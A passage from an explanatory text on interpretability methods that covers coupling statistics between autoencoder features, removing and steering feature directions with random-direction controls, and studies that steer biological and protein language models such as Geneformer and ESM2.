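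p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is active. Jᵢⱼ measures the link between features i and j after allowing for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, as features for different stretches of a circle would. A strong link of either sign suggests that the two features belong to the same manifold.

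In a test on colours, days and temperatures, these links separated the three concepts clearly, but cosine similarity did not. The test used only three features per concept, and cosine similarity can still be useful, since Engels and colleagues found circles by clustering similar directions. Applied to a whole dictionary, the links also revealed a group of features for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing.

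Their results also suggest why dictionaries differ between runs. One autoencoder might learn a feature for Monday and Tuesday, and another a feature for Tuesday and Wednesday. Both can describe the same circle equally well, so the features can change from run to run while the circle stays the same.

### Testing a feature by changing it

An intervention needs a direction to change, which might come from a dictionary or be the difference between the averages of two clusters. If u is that direction with length 1 and m is the average activation, the researcher can remove the feature by setting its coordinate to the average:

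x′ = x − ((x − m) · u) u

Alternatively, the researcher can strengthen the feature by adding a multiple of u, which is called steering. Either way, the researcher has to edit the token vectors at a layer before the last one. Editing the pooled embedding would not affect the model's output, because the model doesn't use that embedding to compute it.

Almost any large enough change will damage the predictions, so the test needs a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions. In 768 dimensions, removing a random direction would look harmless simply because it removes only about 1/768 of the variance on average.

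Suppose removing a "splice site" direction moves each vector by 4 units on average, and the model's probability for the correct base at splice sites falls from 0.95 to 0.60. If 100 random changes of 4 units leave that probability between 0.93 and 0.95, the direction matters. If they also lower it to about 0.60, the result shows only that the model is sensitive to changes of that size. A stricter test replaces the random changes with differences between the average vectors of two random groups of sequences, scaled to 4 units, because these directions are more like those in which real activations vary.

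The researcher should also check predictions that the feature should not affect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does this in a toy network by dividing the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means the edit disrupted the other outputs about as much as the intended one. One of the paper's early tests gave an effect of exactly 0 because the program had pushed a feature in the wrong direction, so it is worth trying both directions before concluding that a feature has no effect.

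Steering with a feature can push activations to values that the model rarely produces by itself, so a change in the output shows that the model responds to that direction but doesn't show that the model normally relies on it. Removing the feature tests whether the model uses it more directly, but this can miss a feature the model uses if the same information is available elsewhere in the model.

#### Evidence from biological models

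*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tests two models of gene activity in single cells by setting one feature at a time to zero and comparing the effect on genes that match the feature's annotation with the effect on other genes. In Geneformer, the average effect was 23 times as large for the matching genes, but the median ratio was only 2.36, so a few very specific features probably account for much of the average. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, which means no specificity, but the test gave every gene the same activity value, and this may have hidden an effect.

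In *Steering Protein Language Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made t-SNE maps of activations from three protein models, in which proteins with high and low predicted heat stability formed partly distinct clusters. They then subtracted the average activation of 100 low-stability proteins from that of 100 high-stability ones, and added the difference at every layer after the input while the model generated new proteins. With the model ESM2, the average predicted stability rose from 56 to 82°C, compared with 64°C when they fine-tuned the model on the stable proteins. They did not test the effect of adding a random vector instead.

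Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be cautious about such scores in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*. Under strong steering towards solubility, ESM-2 produced a protein made entirely of the amino acid glycine. The solubility predictor gave it a 0.99 chance of being soluble, but ESMFold, which predicts protein structures, had a confidence of only 0.35.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the activations in one layer lay from the average for natural proteins. They divided each coordinate's deviation by its usual standard deviation, squared the results and added them up. As steering became stronger, this sum fell from about 1,230 to about 600, close to the 604 for random strings of amino acids. The steered activations had lost much of the variation that distinguishes real proteins from one another.

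Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce the large gain in stability either. At the steering strength that Huang and colleagues used, the predicted stability of similar proteins fell from 51.8 to 46.0°C. At half that strength, it rose to 60.3°C, but ESMFold's confidence dropped from 0.69 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues had to train their own predictors because the original ones were not public, which may explain part of the disagreement. The predictors also take ESM-2's embeddings as input, so steering might raise the predicted stability without making a real protein more stable.

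Zhang and colleagues got their best result by limiting the size of each edit. Predicted stability then rose from 55.3 to 64.1°C, while ESMFold's confidence stayed at 0.71. This is fairly good evidence that the direction affects which amino acids ESM-2 chooses, and that the effect is more than damage. The approach worked less well for solubility. The study also did not compare against random directions of equal size, so other edits might raise the score as much.

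### Using clusters to choose what to test

Huang and colleagues did not need their t-SNE maps to subtract the averages, because they already had a label for each protein. Clusters are more useful when there are no labels. In the three-feature example, subtracting one island's average from the other's gives the animal-or-plant direction almost exactly, even if the researcher does not know what the islands are. The researcher can then look at which sequences lie far along that direction, guess what it represents and test the guess.

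GPN's two clusters of coding sequence, one of them rich in protein kinase genes, would be a good test case. A researcher could take the difference between the clusters' average embeddings as a direction, remove it from GPN's activations for kinase genes on another chromosome, and check whether GPN gets worse at predicting masked bases in those genes while its predictions for other genes stay about the same. If removing random directions of equal size worsens the predictions just as much, the clusters would still reflect a real difference between the sequences, but there would be no reason to think that GPN uses it.
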